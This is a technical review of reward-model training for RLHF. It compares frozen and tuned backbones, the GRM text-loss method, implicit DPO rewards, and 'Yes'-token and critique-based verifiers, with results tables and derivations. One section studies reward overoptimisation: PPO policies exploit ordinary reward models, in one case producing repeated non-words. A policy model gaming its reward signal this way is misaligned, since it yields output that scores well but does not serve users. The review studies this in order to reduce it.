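The frozen backbone did better than the fully trained network on eight of the ten shifts, including the sketch task, where it scored 79.7 against 55.5. The two exceptions were test sets built to resemble the original data closely. Choosing the stopping point and learning rate by accuracy on the shifted images raised the fully trained network's score only to 61.3, still below the 67.1 that the frozen backbone reached with the same selection method.

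The frozen backbone also needs good features. With an older, lower-quality pretrained network, training the full network scored 71% on shifted animal images, while training only a head on the frozen backbone scored 66%. This is consistent with the theory, since a head cannot make up for information that the features lack.

Measurements of the features support the remedy, training the head first, better than the proposed mechanism. On one animal dataset, full training moved the features of familiar images by an average distance of 0.0188 and those of shifted images by 0.0167. The features of familiar images moved more, as predicted, but the difference is small, perhaps because the two sets of images have so much in common. Training the head first cut the distances to 0.0011 and 0.0009.

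### Frozen and tuned backbones in reward models

In *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs*, Yang, Ding and colleagues looked for the same effect in reward models made from Gemma-2B-it. They trained on up to 400,000 pairs from Unified-Feedback, a large collection of comparisons, and tested on held-out pairs from the same source. For unfamiliar pairs they used HHH-Alignment, which covers helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, and human judgments of answers to the MT-Bench questions. The table gives ranking accuracy:

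| Training pairs | Unified-Feedback: frozen | Unified-Feedback: tuned | HHH: frozen | HHH: tuned | MT-Bench: frozen | MT-Bench: tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 62.2 | 66.1 | 68.8 | 65.1 | 67.6 | 67.7 |
| 40,000 | 63.9 | 68.8 | 68.6 | 70.3 | 68.2 | 69.1 |
| 400,000 | 63.8 | 72.1 | 66.4 | 73.4 | 69.5 | 71.2 |

With 8,000 pairs, the results on Unified-Feedback and HHH-Alignment match the pattern in images. Tuning the backbone gained 3.9 points on familiar pairs but lost 3.7 on unfamiliar ones. With 40,000 pairs or more, the tuned backbone did better in every comparison. Yang and colleagues conclude that distortion hurts when data are scarce, but that a large dataset outweighs the harm.

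The evidence for the first half of that conclusion is weak. The two models were level on MT-Bench at 8,000 pairs, so the harm appears on only one of the two unfamiliar tests, HHH-Alignment. That test has only about 220 comparisons, and the frozen backbone's 3.7-point lead amounts to about eight of them. Each score has a standard error of roughly 3 points, so chance could easily have produced the lead. MT-Bench has more judgments, but they concern answers to just 80 questions. Of the three test sets, only the held-out Unified-Feedback set, with 8,000 pairs, is large enough to make gaps of two or three points clearly meaningful.

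Besides freezing, the two reward models also differed in their heads: the frozen backbone had a two-layer head, while the tuned one had a linear head. The tuned backbone seems to have been trained with LoRA rather than full fine-tuning, since the settings for the main experiments specify LoRA with rank 32. Full fine-tuning could distort the features more.

The second half of the conclusion is better supported. With fifty times as many pairs, the frozen model's accuracy on Unified-Feedback rose by less than two points, while the tuned model's rose by six. The frozen model's head had evidently already extracted most of what it could from the hidden state, so more labels helped it little. This resembles Kumar and colleagues' result with the poorer image network, and Sun and colleagues' finding that a tuned backbone made better use of extra labels on helpfulness.

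The amount of data alone probably doesn't explain why fine-tuning the backbone works better than freezing it for reward models. Kumar and colleagues used training sets of 20,000 to over a million images, and the frozen backbone usually did better on shifted images even with the largest set. Reward models' features may start out less suited to the task, so adapting the backbone helps more. A large, varied set of comparisons may also cover more kinds of prompt, so training leaves fewer features unadapted.

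Training the head first and then the whole reward model is the obvious remedy to carry over from images, and it adds little compute, but Yang and colleagues did not try it. There seems to be no published test of how it affects a language reward model's out-of-distribution accuracy. The nearest result is from *DualHeads* (2026), which trained an image generator against a reward head and found that training the head in advance gave a large early lead but the same final result. That experiment measured the generator's reward, not whether the head judged unfamiliar images better.

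### Keeping the unembedding during training

Yang and colleagues' own remedy is the generalizable reward model, or GRM. It keeps the unembedding next to the reward head, with both reading the same hidden states. During training, the reward head learns to rank responses while the unembedding continues to predict text. The combined loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = (1 - \alpha)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{reward}} + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{text}}$$

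The first term is the Bradley-Terry loss. The second term increases when changes to the backbone make text prediction worse, which helps preserve pretrained features that the comparisons don't require. The default α is 0.01, or 0.001 when the reward head is linear. After training, only the reward head is needed to score a response.

Yang and colleagues tried three versions of the text loss. Here π is the probability that the backbone and unembedding give to a response, and β is 0.1:

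- The SFT version, −log σ(β log π(y_c | x)), raises the probability of the chosen response.
- The DPO version raises the probability of the chosen response relative to the rejected one, with both measured against the original model. Its loss is −log σ(β log [π(y_c | x)/π_ref(y_c | x)] − β log [π(y_r | x)/π_ref(y_r | x)]), where π_ref is the original model.
- The reference-free version, −log σ(β log [π(y_c | x)/π(y_r | x)]), drops the original model to save memory.

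The SFT version adds a sigmoid but is close to ordinary supervised fine-tuning. Because a log-probability is never above zero, the gradient of this loss is between β/2 and β times the ordinary gradient, and almost exactly β times for a long response. With α at 0.01 and β at 0.1, the text loss for a long response therefore has almost the same gradient as an ordinary loss with a weight of 0.001. A weight of 0.001 was also the better of the two tested with the ordinary loss.

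For Gemma-2B-it, the results were:

| Method | 40,000 pairs: Unified-Feedback | HHH | MT-Bench | 400,000 pairs: Unified-Feedback | HHH | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward model | 68.8 | 70.3 | 69.1 | 72.1 | 73.4 | 71.2 |
| Average of three reward models | 69.9 | 72.2 | 71.1 | 72.8 | 76.8 | 73.7 |
| GRM, DPO version | 70.2 | 71.6 | 71.3 | 73.8 | 79.2 | 73.4 |
| GRM, reference-free version | 71.4 | 76.6 | 72.1 | 73.9 | 79.7 | 73.0 |
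| GRM, SFT version | 71.5 | 78.7 | 73.0 | 73.2 | 79.8 | 73.4 |

GRM's gain on HHH-Alignment with 400,000 pairs, from 73.4 to 79.8, amounts to about 14 more correct comparisons, which alone would be only moderately convincing. But GRM also beat the ordinary reward model on both other tests and at every data size. With 8,000 pairs, it scored 69.0, 71.9 and 69.8 on the three tests, ahead of both the frozen and the tuned backbone. It also improved on familiar pairs, so the text loss does more than trade accuracy on familiar pairs for accuracy on unfamiliar ones.

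On RewardBench, a larger test, GRM with a linear head and the SFT loss raised the average for Mistral-7B-Instruct from 76.3 to 79.5 with 400,000 pairs, and from 68.2 to 78.3 with 40,000. Most of the gain with 40,000 pairs came from reasoning, where the score rose from 57.9 to 82.5. On the same data, another small change to the loss lowered the reasoning score from 57.9 to 43.6. A third change, label smoothing, which penalises overconfident predictions, raised it from 57.9 to 79.7 but lowered the chatbot-trickery and safety scores. The reasoning score varies so much with small changes to the loss that it is weak evidence for any one method.

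GRM's linear heads did at least as well on RewardBench as its two-layer heads in most comparisons, but the two used different values of α, so these comparisons don't isolate the effect of the head type.

The team also trained all the weights of a Llama-3-8B-Instruct model for one pass over a large public preference dataset. The resulting reward model scored 87.0 on RewardBench, compared with 84.7 for another group's ordinary reward model from the same checkpoint and data. The comparison isn't controlled, because the two groups' training recipes could differ in other ways. The evidence about GRM is most limited for full fine-tuning, where Kumar and colleagues' theory most directly predicts harm.

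### The argument from an adversarial policy

Yang and colleagues derive the text loss from the idea that a reward model should withstand a policy that looks for its mistakes. They start from the objective

$$\min_\theta \; \mathcal{L}_{\text{reward}}(\theta) + \gamma \max_\pi \Big( \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r_\theta(x, y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) \Big)$$

Here θ denotes the reward model's weights. The expression in large brackets is the policy's objective in the third step of RLHF. Its penalty is the KL divergence, which is the average log-ratio between the policy's and the reference model's probabilities. The reward model should fit the comparisons while keeping the highest value that any policy can reach on this objective low.

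The best policy for a given reward has a known formula:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r_\theta(x, y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

Z(x) is a sum over every possible response, which makes the probabilities add up to one. The policy's gain works out as β log Z(x), but nobody can compute a sum over all possible texts. To avoid it, the derivation assumes some fixed set of responses with an average reward of zero. Solving the formula for the reward and averaging over these responses gives

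$$\beta \log Z(x) = -\beta\, \mathbb{E}\big[\log \pi^*(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big]$$

where the average also runs over the prompts. The policy therefore gains little if it still gives these responses a high probability. If they are the chosen responses in the dataset, reducing the policy's gain becomes supervised fine-tuning of π* on those responses. The DPO version comes from rewriting part of the reward loss in terms of π*.

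Choosing those responses requires the mild assumption that their average reward is zero. Adding a constant to every reward doesn't change the Bradley-Terry loss, so the average could be shifted to zero, although GRM's training doesn't enforce this.

The next step is much less rigorous. In the formula, the reward fully determines π*, so raising the reward for a bad response also changes π* and the penalty. GRM replaces π* with the probabilities from the unembedding, which has its own weights, so nothing ties those probabilities to the reward. The reward head could give an absurd response an enormous score without changing the text loss. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they relax this link, and the derivation no longer guarantees protection against an adversarial policy. The simpler argument still applies, that predicting text keeps the hidden states in good condition.

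Two additional experiments favour this simpler argument. In the first, the unembedding was trained on ordinary pretraining text instead of chosen responses. With 400,000 pairs, this worked about as well, scoring 79.2 on HHH-Alignment and 74.3 on MT-Bench. The adversarial argument doesn't involve web pages and books, but training on them would help preserve pretrained features. With 40,000 pairs, chosen responses did better on HHH-Alignment, scoring 78.7 against 74.5, so training on the right kind of text also seems to help.

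The second experiment dropped the unembedding and raised the rewards of chosen responses directly. This was closer to the adversarial objective, but it produced only small, inconsistent gains with 400,000 pairs and no overall gain with 40,000. It also left out Z(x), the term that holds down the rewards of all other responses, so it was not a full test of that objective.

### Does the better accuracy survive optimisation?

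To measure overoptimisation, Yang and colleagues used a 7-billion-parameter reward model as the gold standard. It labelled 20,000 pairs, on which they trained ordinary reward models and GRMs. They then used each one for best-of-n sampling, where the policy writes n responses and the reward model picks the one with the highest score. With n ranging from 1 to 405, this covers a distance from the starting policy of

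$$\mathrm{KL} = \log n - \frac{n - 1}{n}$$

or about 5 at most. For some ordinary reward models, the gold score levelled off or fell beyond a distance of 4, which is roughly 150 responses, while their own scores kept rising. GRM's gold score rose throughout. With reward models made from the 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, GRM reached a gold score of 1.5, against 0.5 for the ordinary one.

PPO exploited the reward models more severely. With the ordinary ones, the gold score began to fall early in training, whereas with GRM it continued to rise. In one sample output, the policy trained against an ordinary reward model was asked how to fly a kite, and it summarised the conversation and advised the user to do some research. A policy trained against the lowest score from three reward models produced a long string of repeated non-words.

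GPT-4o then compared the policies' answers to 100 prompts. When the reward model was built on Gemma, GPT-4o preferred the GRM-trained policy's answer on 68 prompts and the ordinary policy's on 27. When it was built on Mistral, the split was 73 to 21. These margins are too wide to be chance, even in a sample this small.

These results are the best evidence that preserving the backbone helps in policy training, where it matters most. But the test was unusually harsh. PPO ran with no penalty for moving away from the starting model, so only the reward model restrained the policy. A normal penalty would probably have protected the ordinary reward models for longer and narrowed the gap. The gold model was also trained on Unified-Feedback, which supplied the prompts, so its scores are weak evidence of quality on other kinds of request.

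GRM did well with faulty labels too. When 25% of the training pairs had their chosen and rejected responses swapped, most of the other reward models tested were overoptimised sooner, but GRM's gold score still peaked above 1.0 without a large decline.

### Rival methods and the lack of replication

No independent group seems to have repeated the comparison at 8,000, 40,000 and 400,000 pairs, or tested GRM against an ordinary reward model over several seeds. Liu and colleagues compared SparseRM with GRM and other methods, and their results are consistent with the idea that freezing the pretrained weights helps when labels are scarce. But they measured accuracy on the kinds of pair seen in training, so SparseRM's advantage may come from less overfitting rather than from undistorted features.

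*Alignment Tampering* (2026) describes two other methods for protecting reward models, both from 2024. One of them, WARM, trains several reward models from the same starting weights with different settings, then averages their weights into one model. This model has some of the robustness of an ensemble but takes no more compute to run than a single reward model.

InfoRM trains the reward model's internal representation to keep information about which response people prefer and to discard other information about the response. GRM does almost the opposite, training the hidden states to retain enough detail to predict the text. GRM should help more if reward models fail because they lose useful features, while InfoRM should help more if they fail because they rely on irrelevant ones, such as length. Both problems probably occur, and comparing the two methods on the same backbone would show which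 is more serious.

Theory offers little guidance so far. *How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization* (2026) points out that most theoretical work on learning from preferences assumes a linear reward on fixed, known features, which cannot be distorted. The paper instead analyses a network that first learns its features and then fits a reward to them, and evaluates the reward by the quality of the policy it produces. But it assumes Gaussian inputs, which are very different from a chatbot's hidden states.

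### Adapters, learning rate and number of passes

A developer can also reduce the damage by limiting how much the backbone's weights change. *Fine-Tuning without Distortion*, the abstract of a NeurIPS talk, recommends training only selected parts of a model, such as the head or the embedding layer, to preserve pretrained information. LoRA is based on the same idea.

LoRA's added matrices still change the hidden states, though, and the gradients that train those matrices pass through the new head. If the 8,000-pair result on HHH-Alignment is real, it shows distortion in a model that apparently used LoRA. The text loss also improved LoRA-trained reward models throughout, which suggests that adapters alone don't preserve everything useful. A comparison of adapters and full fine-tuning with the same data, head and starting checkpoint is missing.

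Lowering the learning rate for the whole network reduces how far its weights move in a given number of steps, but in Kumar and colleagues' linear model it doesn't change where training ends up. The ratio between the two layers' learning rates matters more, because a head with a higher learning rate can reach a sensible direction before the backbone has moved far. On one image dataset, training the head first worked better than either using a higher learning rate for the head or explicitly penalizing changes to the network.

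Malik and colleagues saw accuracy fall with extra passes at a high learning rate. The cause could be feature distortion or ordinary overfitting, in which the reward model memorises its training pairs. Both can lower ranking accuracy, but a developer could tell them apart by fitting a new head to the tuned backbone with a few unfamiliar comparisons. If accuracy recovered, the backbone would still have the useful features, and the old head would have caused the loss.

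Yang and colleagues chose the number of passes over the training data by watching the loss on held-out pairs. With LoRA, the loss levelled off during the second pass and did not improve in the third, so they trained for two. For full fine-tuning, which they consider more prone to overfitting, they used one pass and a learning rate five times lower. A held-out set from the same source can detect overfitting but not distortion of the pretrained features, because distorted features still work on pairs similar to the training data.

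Training a reward model for longer doesn't necessarily make it worse for reinforcement learning. In Malik and colleagues' PPO experiments, several of the reward models that produced good policies had trained for more than one pass over the data.

### How much results vary between seeds

If the early updates depend on the random head, different random heads should produce different backbones. The resulting models should give similar outputs on familiar inputs and different outputs on unfamiliar ones, as in the example above, where starting heads of 1 and −1 gave the same output for (1, 0) and opposite outputs for (0, 1). Measuring how much outputs vary between seeds outside the training data would therefore test the theory.

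In image tasks, the accuracy of fully fine-tuned networks sometimes varies much more between runs on shifted images than on familiar ones. Over three runs, the 90% confidence intervals were ±0.6 points on familiar sketches and ±2.2 on the shifted images. In the satellite task, they were ±0.3 on familiar images and ±3.5 on shifted ones. With a frozen backbone, the intervals on the same two sets of shifted images were ±0.6 and less than ±0.1, respectively. But on another dataset, the frozen backbone varied more than the fine-tuned one, by ±1.3 against ±0.2. Three runs give only a rough idea of the spread.

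Few measurements have been made on reward models. Huang et al. trained reward models with four seeds and found similar accuracy, but on familiar summaries, where the theory predicts little variation. Stiennon et al. and Malik et al. reported their best runs, and OpenAI gave no figures for the instability of its largest InstructGPT reward models.

Yang and colleagues trained reward models with three seeds but reported only the combined scores, which give indirect evidence of how much the models disagreed. With 400,000 training pairs, averaging the three models' scores gained 0.7 points on Unified-Feedback, 3.4 on HHH-Alignment and 2.5 on MT-Bench. Averaging can help only where the models disagree, so they probably disagreed more on the unfamiliar pairs in HHH-Alignment and MT-Bench. With 40,000 pairs, the gains were closer together, at 1.1, 1.9 and 2.0.

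*Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) measures disagreement between ten reward heads on one Gemma-2B-it backbone. The researchers partly trained the whole model with one head, added nine more, then froze the backbone and trained only the heads. This last stage trains just 20,480 weights, so estimating uncertainty this way takes little compute. But all ten heads use the same hidden states, so the method cannot detect variation that comes from training the backbone. Some of the variance in the heads' raw rewards may also come from different zero points rather than different rankings.

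Results from ordinary language models suggest that the missing measurements of variation between seeds matter. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) repeated LoRA fine-tuning, changing only the seed, which sets the starting adapter weights and the order of the data. The variation between runs was roughly twice the error bar that researchers usually report, which covers only the choice of test questions. If reward models behave similarly, many of the one- and two-point differences between methods could be due to the seed.

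Comparing an ordinary reward model, one with the head trained first, and a GRM, with ten seeds each, would settle much of this. It would take around 900 GPU-hours, based on the roughly 30 that Yang and colleagues needed to train a 2-billion-parameter reward model on 40,000 pairs. That is a fifth of what Ahrabian and colleagues used to compare checkpoints. Including frozen backbones would add little compute. The harder requirement is a test set with several thousand unfamiliar pairs, because HHH-Alignment is too small to measure the differences.

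## Keeping the original output layer as the source of the reward

GRM keeps the unembedding during training only to protect the hidden states, and a separate reward head still computes the score. Other designs have no reward head and compute the score from the unembedding's token probabilities. An implicit reward model uses the probability of the response. A generative reward model is prompted with a question about the response, such as whether it is correct, and the score is the probability it assigns to the answer "Yes". Some generative reward models generate a critique before answering.

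### The probability of a response as its reward

The implicit reward comes from *Direct Preference Optimization*, which starts from the formula for the best policy under a given reward. Solving that formula for the reward gives

$$r(x, y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The last term is the same for every response to a prompt, so it cancels in the Bradley-Terry loss. Dropping it leaves the implicit reward:

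$$r(x, y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

Here π is the language model in training, π_ref is a frozen copy of its starting version, and β is a positive constant. The developer trains π on the usual comparisons with the usual loss, and the result is both a reward model and a policy. Before training, π and π_ref are identical, so every response has a reward of 0.

The probability of a response is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so the implicit reward is a sum with one term per token. If training doubles the probability of one token and halves that of another, the two terms cancel. A reward head instead computes the reward from a single hidden state at the end of the response.

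Several groups had noticed that implicit reward models rank responses less accurately than models with a reward head, especially on unfamiliar data. Razin and colleagues set out to explain why this gap exists even though the two types can share their starting checkpoint, training data and loss.

### Why the exact words matter

The mechanism is easiest to see with one-token responses. Each row of the unembedding matrix belongs to one token, and the model predicts a one-token response from the hidden state at the end of the prompt, which does not depend on the response. If the backbone is frozen and the judge preferred "yes" to "no", a training step adds a multiple of that hidden state to the row for "yes", subtracts the same multiple from the row for "no", and leaves every other row unchanged.

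The table follows a vocabulary of four words after training has raised the score of "yes" by 0.5 and lowered that of "no" by 0.5, with β set to 1:

| Response | Role | Probability before | Probability after | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "yes" | chosen in training | 0.30 | 0.46 | +0.43 |
| "no" | rejected in training | 0.30 | 0.17 | −0.57 |
| "sure" | unseen | 0.20 | 0.19 | −0.07 |
| "never" | unseen | 0.20 | 0.19 | −0.07 |

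"Sure" and "never" have exactly the same reward after the update. The model may represent them very differently, but the update could not use that difference.

Razin and colleagues prove this under the same strict assumptions as their result for reward heads, including fixed hidden states and one-token training responses. They also assume that the implicit model can rank the whole training set correctly and that its reference is the starting model. With a small enough learning rate, the implicit model learns to rank all the training pairs correctly. But on pairs of one-token responses that don't occur in the training set, its accuracy stays at exactly 50%, however long it trains and however good the hidden states are. A reward head doesn't have this limit because its input hidden state already includes the response.

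The one-token assumption does much of the work here. In a longer response, the model predicts each later token from a hidden state that reflects the earlier ones, so the meaning of the response can enter the reward. For responses of any length and a frozen backbone, one training step changes the implicit reward of another response by approximately

$$\Delta r \approx \eta g \beta^2 \Big( \sum_{k,l} \rho^{c}_{kl}\; h_k \cdot h^{c}_l \;-\; \sum_{k,l} \rho^{r}_{kl}\; h_k \cdot h^{r}_l \Big)$$

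Here η and g have the same meaning as in the update for a linear head. The vector h_k is the hidden state from which the model predicts token k of the other response, and the vectors marked c and r are the corresponding states for the chosen and rejected responses. The coefficients ρ have no counterpart in a linear head. For token a at position k of the other response and token b at position l of a training response,

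$$\rho_{kl} = \mathbb{1}[a = b] - p_l(a) - p_k(b) + \sum_v p_k(v)\, p_l(v)$$

where p_k and p_l are the model's next-token probabilities at the two positions. If the tokens match, the coefficient is positive. If they differ, it can be negative.

Suppose the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.5, "sure" 0.4 and "certainly" 0.1 at both positions. The sum at the end of the formula is then 0.42. If both the chosen response and the other response have "yes", the coefficient is 1 − 0.5 − 0.5 + 0.42 = 0.42. If the other response has "sure" instead, it is 0 − 0.4 − 0.5 + 0.42 = −0.48. Preferring "yes" therefore lowers the reward of "sure" when the hidden states are similar. The coefficient is most negative when each word is likely in the other's place, so a good synonym can lose more reward than an unlikely word. The signs reverse for the rejected response, so its paraphrases can gain reward.

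### A test with paraphrases

The experiment on agreeing and disagreeing, in which models with a reward head ranked every paraphrase correctly, also tested this prediction. Razin and colleagues trained models on 80 prompts with chosen responses such as "A truthful reply is yes" and rejected ones such as "My judgement: no". They then tested them on pairs such as "My response would be certainly" against "I lean toward nope".

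The implicit models ranked all the original responses correctly. Their accuracy on the paraphrases was 2.2% for the training prompts and 1.9% for new prompts. Other learning rates and values of β gave similar results.

An accuracy of 2% is far worse than guessing, so the models had learned something that systematically reversed the ranking. The wording of the examples may have contributed, since two of the four rejected training responses begin with "My", and so do both of the chosen paraphrases. Training made "My" a less likely opening, which by itself would lower the reward of the paraphrases that should have won. Paraphrases with other openings might have given a less extreme figure, but the formula does predict that the reward will depend on the opening word in this way.

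### Judging without being able to generate

Before this work, some researchers had suggested a different reason for the lower accuracy of implicit reward models. Such a model raises the probability of good responses, so it seems to learn to write them as well as recognise them. Having to learn both might make it less accurate in tasks where writing a correct answer is harder than checking one.

Razin and colleagues prove that an implicit reward model can rank correct responses above incorrect ones without becoming much more likely to generate them. They multiply the starting model's probability of each correct response by e^(δ/β), then rescale so that the probabilities add up to one. Every correct response then has a reward exactly δ above every incorrect one, so the ranking accuracy is perfect. The total probability of a correct response rises by a factor of at most e^(δ/β), which is about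 2.7 when β and δ are both 0.01. A model that started with a one in a trillion chance of generating a correct response would still have less than a three in a trillion chance.

The team checked this on Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a graph that visit every vertex once and return to the start. Checking a proposed route is easy, but nobody knows a fast way to find a valid one in every graph. Each prompt described a graph with 10 vertices, the chosen response was a valid route and the rejected response an invalid one. After training on 1,000 such examples, implicit models built from Pythia-1B ranked 99.3% of 200 test pairs correctly, compared with 98.0% for models with a reward head. The implicit models never produced a valid route when asked to write one for each training and test graph.

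This refutes the claim that implicit models must learn to generate before they can judge. It doesn't show that the double role is harmless in every task, since the experiment covers one artificial puzzle with a rigid format and the theorem concerns only ranking accuracy. Razin and colleagues accept that the difficulty of generating might still explain why policies trained with DPO often do worse than those trained by reinforcement learning against a separate reward model.

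### The probability of "Yes" as a linear head

In *Generative Verifiers*, Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues (2024) instead give the reward model a maths problem and a proposed solution, followed by the question "Is the answer correct (Yes/No)?" The score is the probability of "Yes" as the next token. Training is ordinary supervised fine-tuning, with "Yes" as the target after correct solutions and "No" after incorrect ones.

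This looks unlike a reward head, but the arithmetic is almost the same. Let h be the hidden state after the question, and let u_Yes and u_No be the rows of the unembedding for the two answers. The softmax divides the exponentials of all the token scores by the same sum, which cancels when one probability is divided by another:

$$\log \frac{p(\text{Yes})}{p(\text{No})} = u_{\text{Yes}} \cdot h - u_{\text{No}} \cdot h = (u_{\text{Yes}} - u_{\text{No}}) \cdot h$$

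The log-odds of "Yes" against "No" are the output of a linear reward head whose weights are the difference between the two tokens' rows in the unembedding matrix. If the scores of the two tokens are 14.2 and 13.0, the log-odds are 1.2, and "Yes" has 77% of their combined probability.

This head differs from one that starts at zero or in a random direction because its starting weights point from "No" to "Yes". It can therefore rank responses before any preference training, as accurately as the language model can answer the question. That accuracy depends on the wording of the question, which becomes part of the reward model.

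Starting with a meaningful head might also protect the backbone, since Kumar and colleagues' theory predicts more feature distortion the further the starting head is from the right one. The "Yes" direction could be closer than a random head, without training the head separately first. Nobody seems to have tested this on reward models, although the test would be simple. A developer could copy the difference between the two rows into an ordinary reward head, delete the rest of the unembedding, and compare the result with a random head on the same input.

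The similarity extends to training. If a developer applies the Bradley-Terry loss to the log-odds with a frozen backbone, each step updates both rows and changes their difference by exactly twice the update of an ordinary linear head. Zhang and colleagues' loss gives a more complicated formula because it is computed on each response separately. Razin and colleagues derived that formula and found that the words of a response still affect the update mainly through the hidden state. "Yes"-token models also ranked all the paraphrases correctly in the experiment on agreement.

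Developers can use either the probability or the log-odds as the reward. The two rank responses identically when "Yes" and "No" take up all the probability, but they differ in scale. Log-odds of 5 and 7 correspond to probabilities of 0.993 and 0.999, so a gap of 2 shrinks to about 0.006. This doesn't change which of several responses scores best, but a policy trained on the probabilities with reinforcement learning would get a much weaker signal. *RLBFF* (2025) uses the log-odds and adds to the prompt a written principle that the response should satisfy. It calls the result a scalar reward model, a term most papers reserve for models with a new head.

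### A verifier built on one vocabulary score

An earlier design sits between a new head and a "Yes" token. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, built reward models from GPT-3 to check solutions to school maths problems. They picked a special token in the vocabulary and computed

$$r = a\,(u_s \cdot h) + b$$

where u_s is that token's row in the unembedding, and a and b are the only two new parameters. This too is a linear head, with weights a·u_s. The token was reserved for the verifier, so its row presumably had no prior connection with correctness, and the starting scores would mean little. The advantage of the design is that the scores of all other tokens can go on predicting text.

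"Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems" fine-tuned a language model on 7,500 problems, had it write 100 solutions to each, and labelled each solution correct or incorrect by its final answer. It then trained the verifier jointly on these labels and on ordinary text prediction. Adding text prediction improved the verifier throughout, which agrees with the later results for GRM. Starting the verifier from the model that wrote the solutions worked slightly better than starting it from plain GPT-3.

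Cobbe and colleagues also trained the verifier to predict correctness after every token of a solution, whereas most reward models are trained to predict only after the last one. These verifiers learned more slowly at first but became more accurate and overfitted less. The team suggests that scoring every token encourages the network to evaluate the reasoning instead of memorising final answers.

A 6-billion-parameter generator solved slightly more problems than a fine-tuned 175-billion-parameter model that answered once, when a verifier of the generator's size picked the best of its 100 solutions to each problem. Accuracy kept rising up to 400 solutions per problem and then fell, because a larger pool contains more wrong solutions that the verifier scores highly. The paper doesn't compare this head with a new one, so it gives no evidence on whether using an existing row of the output layer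 helps.

### Three sources of reward on the same six models

The most direct comparison comes from Razin and colleagues. They took six instruction-tuned models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, and turned each into a model with a reward head, a "Yes"-token model and an implicit model. One set of runs used 2,000 chat comparisons from UltraFeedback and the other 1,000 maths comparisons from RewardMATH. The "Yes"-token models wrote no critiques. The table gives ranking accuracy, averaged over the six models and three seeds:

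| Training data | Test data | Reward head | "Yes" token | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | Held-out UltraFeedback | 75.2 | 71.4 | 64.6 |
| UltraFeedback | The same, paraphrased or translated | 66.5 | 66.6 | 60.2 |
| UltraFeedback | Maths and code | 62.1 | 61.6 | 72.0 |
| RewardMATH | Held-out RewardMATH | 97.1 | 97.9 | 97.2 |
| RewardMATH | RewardBench maths | 98.8 | 91.8 | 51.5 |
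| RewardMATH | Chat and code | 50.5 | 56.3 | 51.7 |

The fifth row fits the theory best. Implicit models trained on RewardMATH ranked its held-out pairs almost perfectly but did barely better than chance on RewardBench's maths pairs. Implicit models trained on chat scored 73.7% on those same RewardBench pairs, which suggests that the maths-trained models had learned how RewardMATH solutions are worded.

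The chat results support the theory less clearly. When GPT-4.1 paraphrased the test responses, accuracy fell by 6.7 points for the implicit models and 6.5 points for the models with a reward head. The implicit models were much less accurate than the models with a reward head on paraphrases, but the gap was nearly as large on the original wording. Razin and colleagues argue that held-out chat responses already amount to a change of wording, since they are similar in kind to the training responses but use different words. That is plausible, but it makes the theory harder to test on chat data.

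Implicit models did better than reward heads when the test subject differed from the training subject. After training on chat, they scored 22 points higher on RewardBench's maths pairs and 8 points higher on code, though the two types were level on RewardMATH. After training on maths, they scored 14 points higher on code, while neither type reached 50% on chat. The cause is unknown. The team repeated the chat runs for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with a head that reads the average hidden state of all tokens, and with an implicit reward that leaves out the reference model. The pattern held in both cases, so neither the use of every token nor the reference model explains it.

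For reinforcement learning, robustness to wording probably matters more, because the policy usually trains on a fixed set of prompts and keeps changing how it phrases its answers. The reward heads also separated responses more widely, with an average gap between the two rewards of 1.01 standard deviations on held-out chat pairs, compared with 0.81 for the implicit models. Earlier work by members of the team had found that small differences in reward slow policy training.

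Neither the reward head nor the "Yes" token is consistently better in the table. The head scored 3.8 points higher on familiar chat and 7.0 higher on RewardBench maths, while the "Yes" token scored 5.8 higher when the subject changed from maths to chat and code. The loss may explain part of the difference. The "Yes"-token models learned to answer "Yes" for every chosen response and "No" for every rejected one, although a rejected chat response may be quite good. In maths, the rejected answer is wrong, and the two methods did equally well on held-out maths pairs. Training the "Yes"-token models with the Bradley-Terry loss would show how much the loss contributes.

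### A critique before the score

The "Yes" token has one possibility that a plain reward head lacks, which is that the model can write before it answers. Zhang and colleagues' second version starts from the instruction "Let's verify step by step", writes out a check of the solution, and then answers the question. The score is again the probability of "Yes", which now depends on what the model has just written. Since a single check can contain mistakes, the team usually generated 32 and averaged:

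$$r(x, y) = \frac{1}{K} \sum_{i=1}^{K} p(\text{Yes} \mid x, y, v_i), \qquad K = 32$$

where v_i is the i-th written check.

In one example, a man replaces a $60 cable package with three streaming services. Netflix costs $10, and the other two cost $10 each with 20% off for taking both. The proposed solution overlooks "each" and counts $8 for the pair instead of $16. A verifier that outputs only a score rated this solution 0.999. The written check caught the mistake, and the average score over 32 checks was 0.0015.

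The model needs written checks to learn from. For school maths problems, Zhang and colleagues had a language model write them and kept only those that reached the right verdict. This filter is weak on its own because a poor check reaches the right verdict by chance half the time. They therefore also showed the language model a reference solution while it wrote the checks, then removed the reference from the training data.

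When a verifier built from the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 chose among solutions by Gemini 1.0 Pro, the share of school maths problems solved rose from 73% to 93.4%. On competition problems, which the verifier had never trained on, the share rose from 28% to 44.6%.

These gains do not show that the original output layer is a better source of reward than a new head, because both verifiers in the comparison keep that layer. The paper's conventional verifier also reads its score from a special token in the vocabulary, as Cobbe and colleagues' did. The two verifiers differ in the question, the written checks, the averaging, and the extra training in writing correct solutions.

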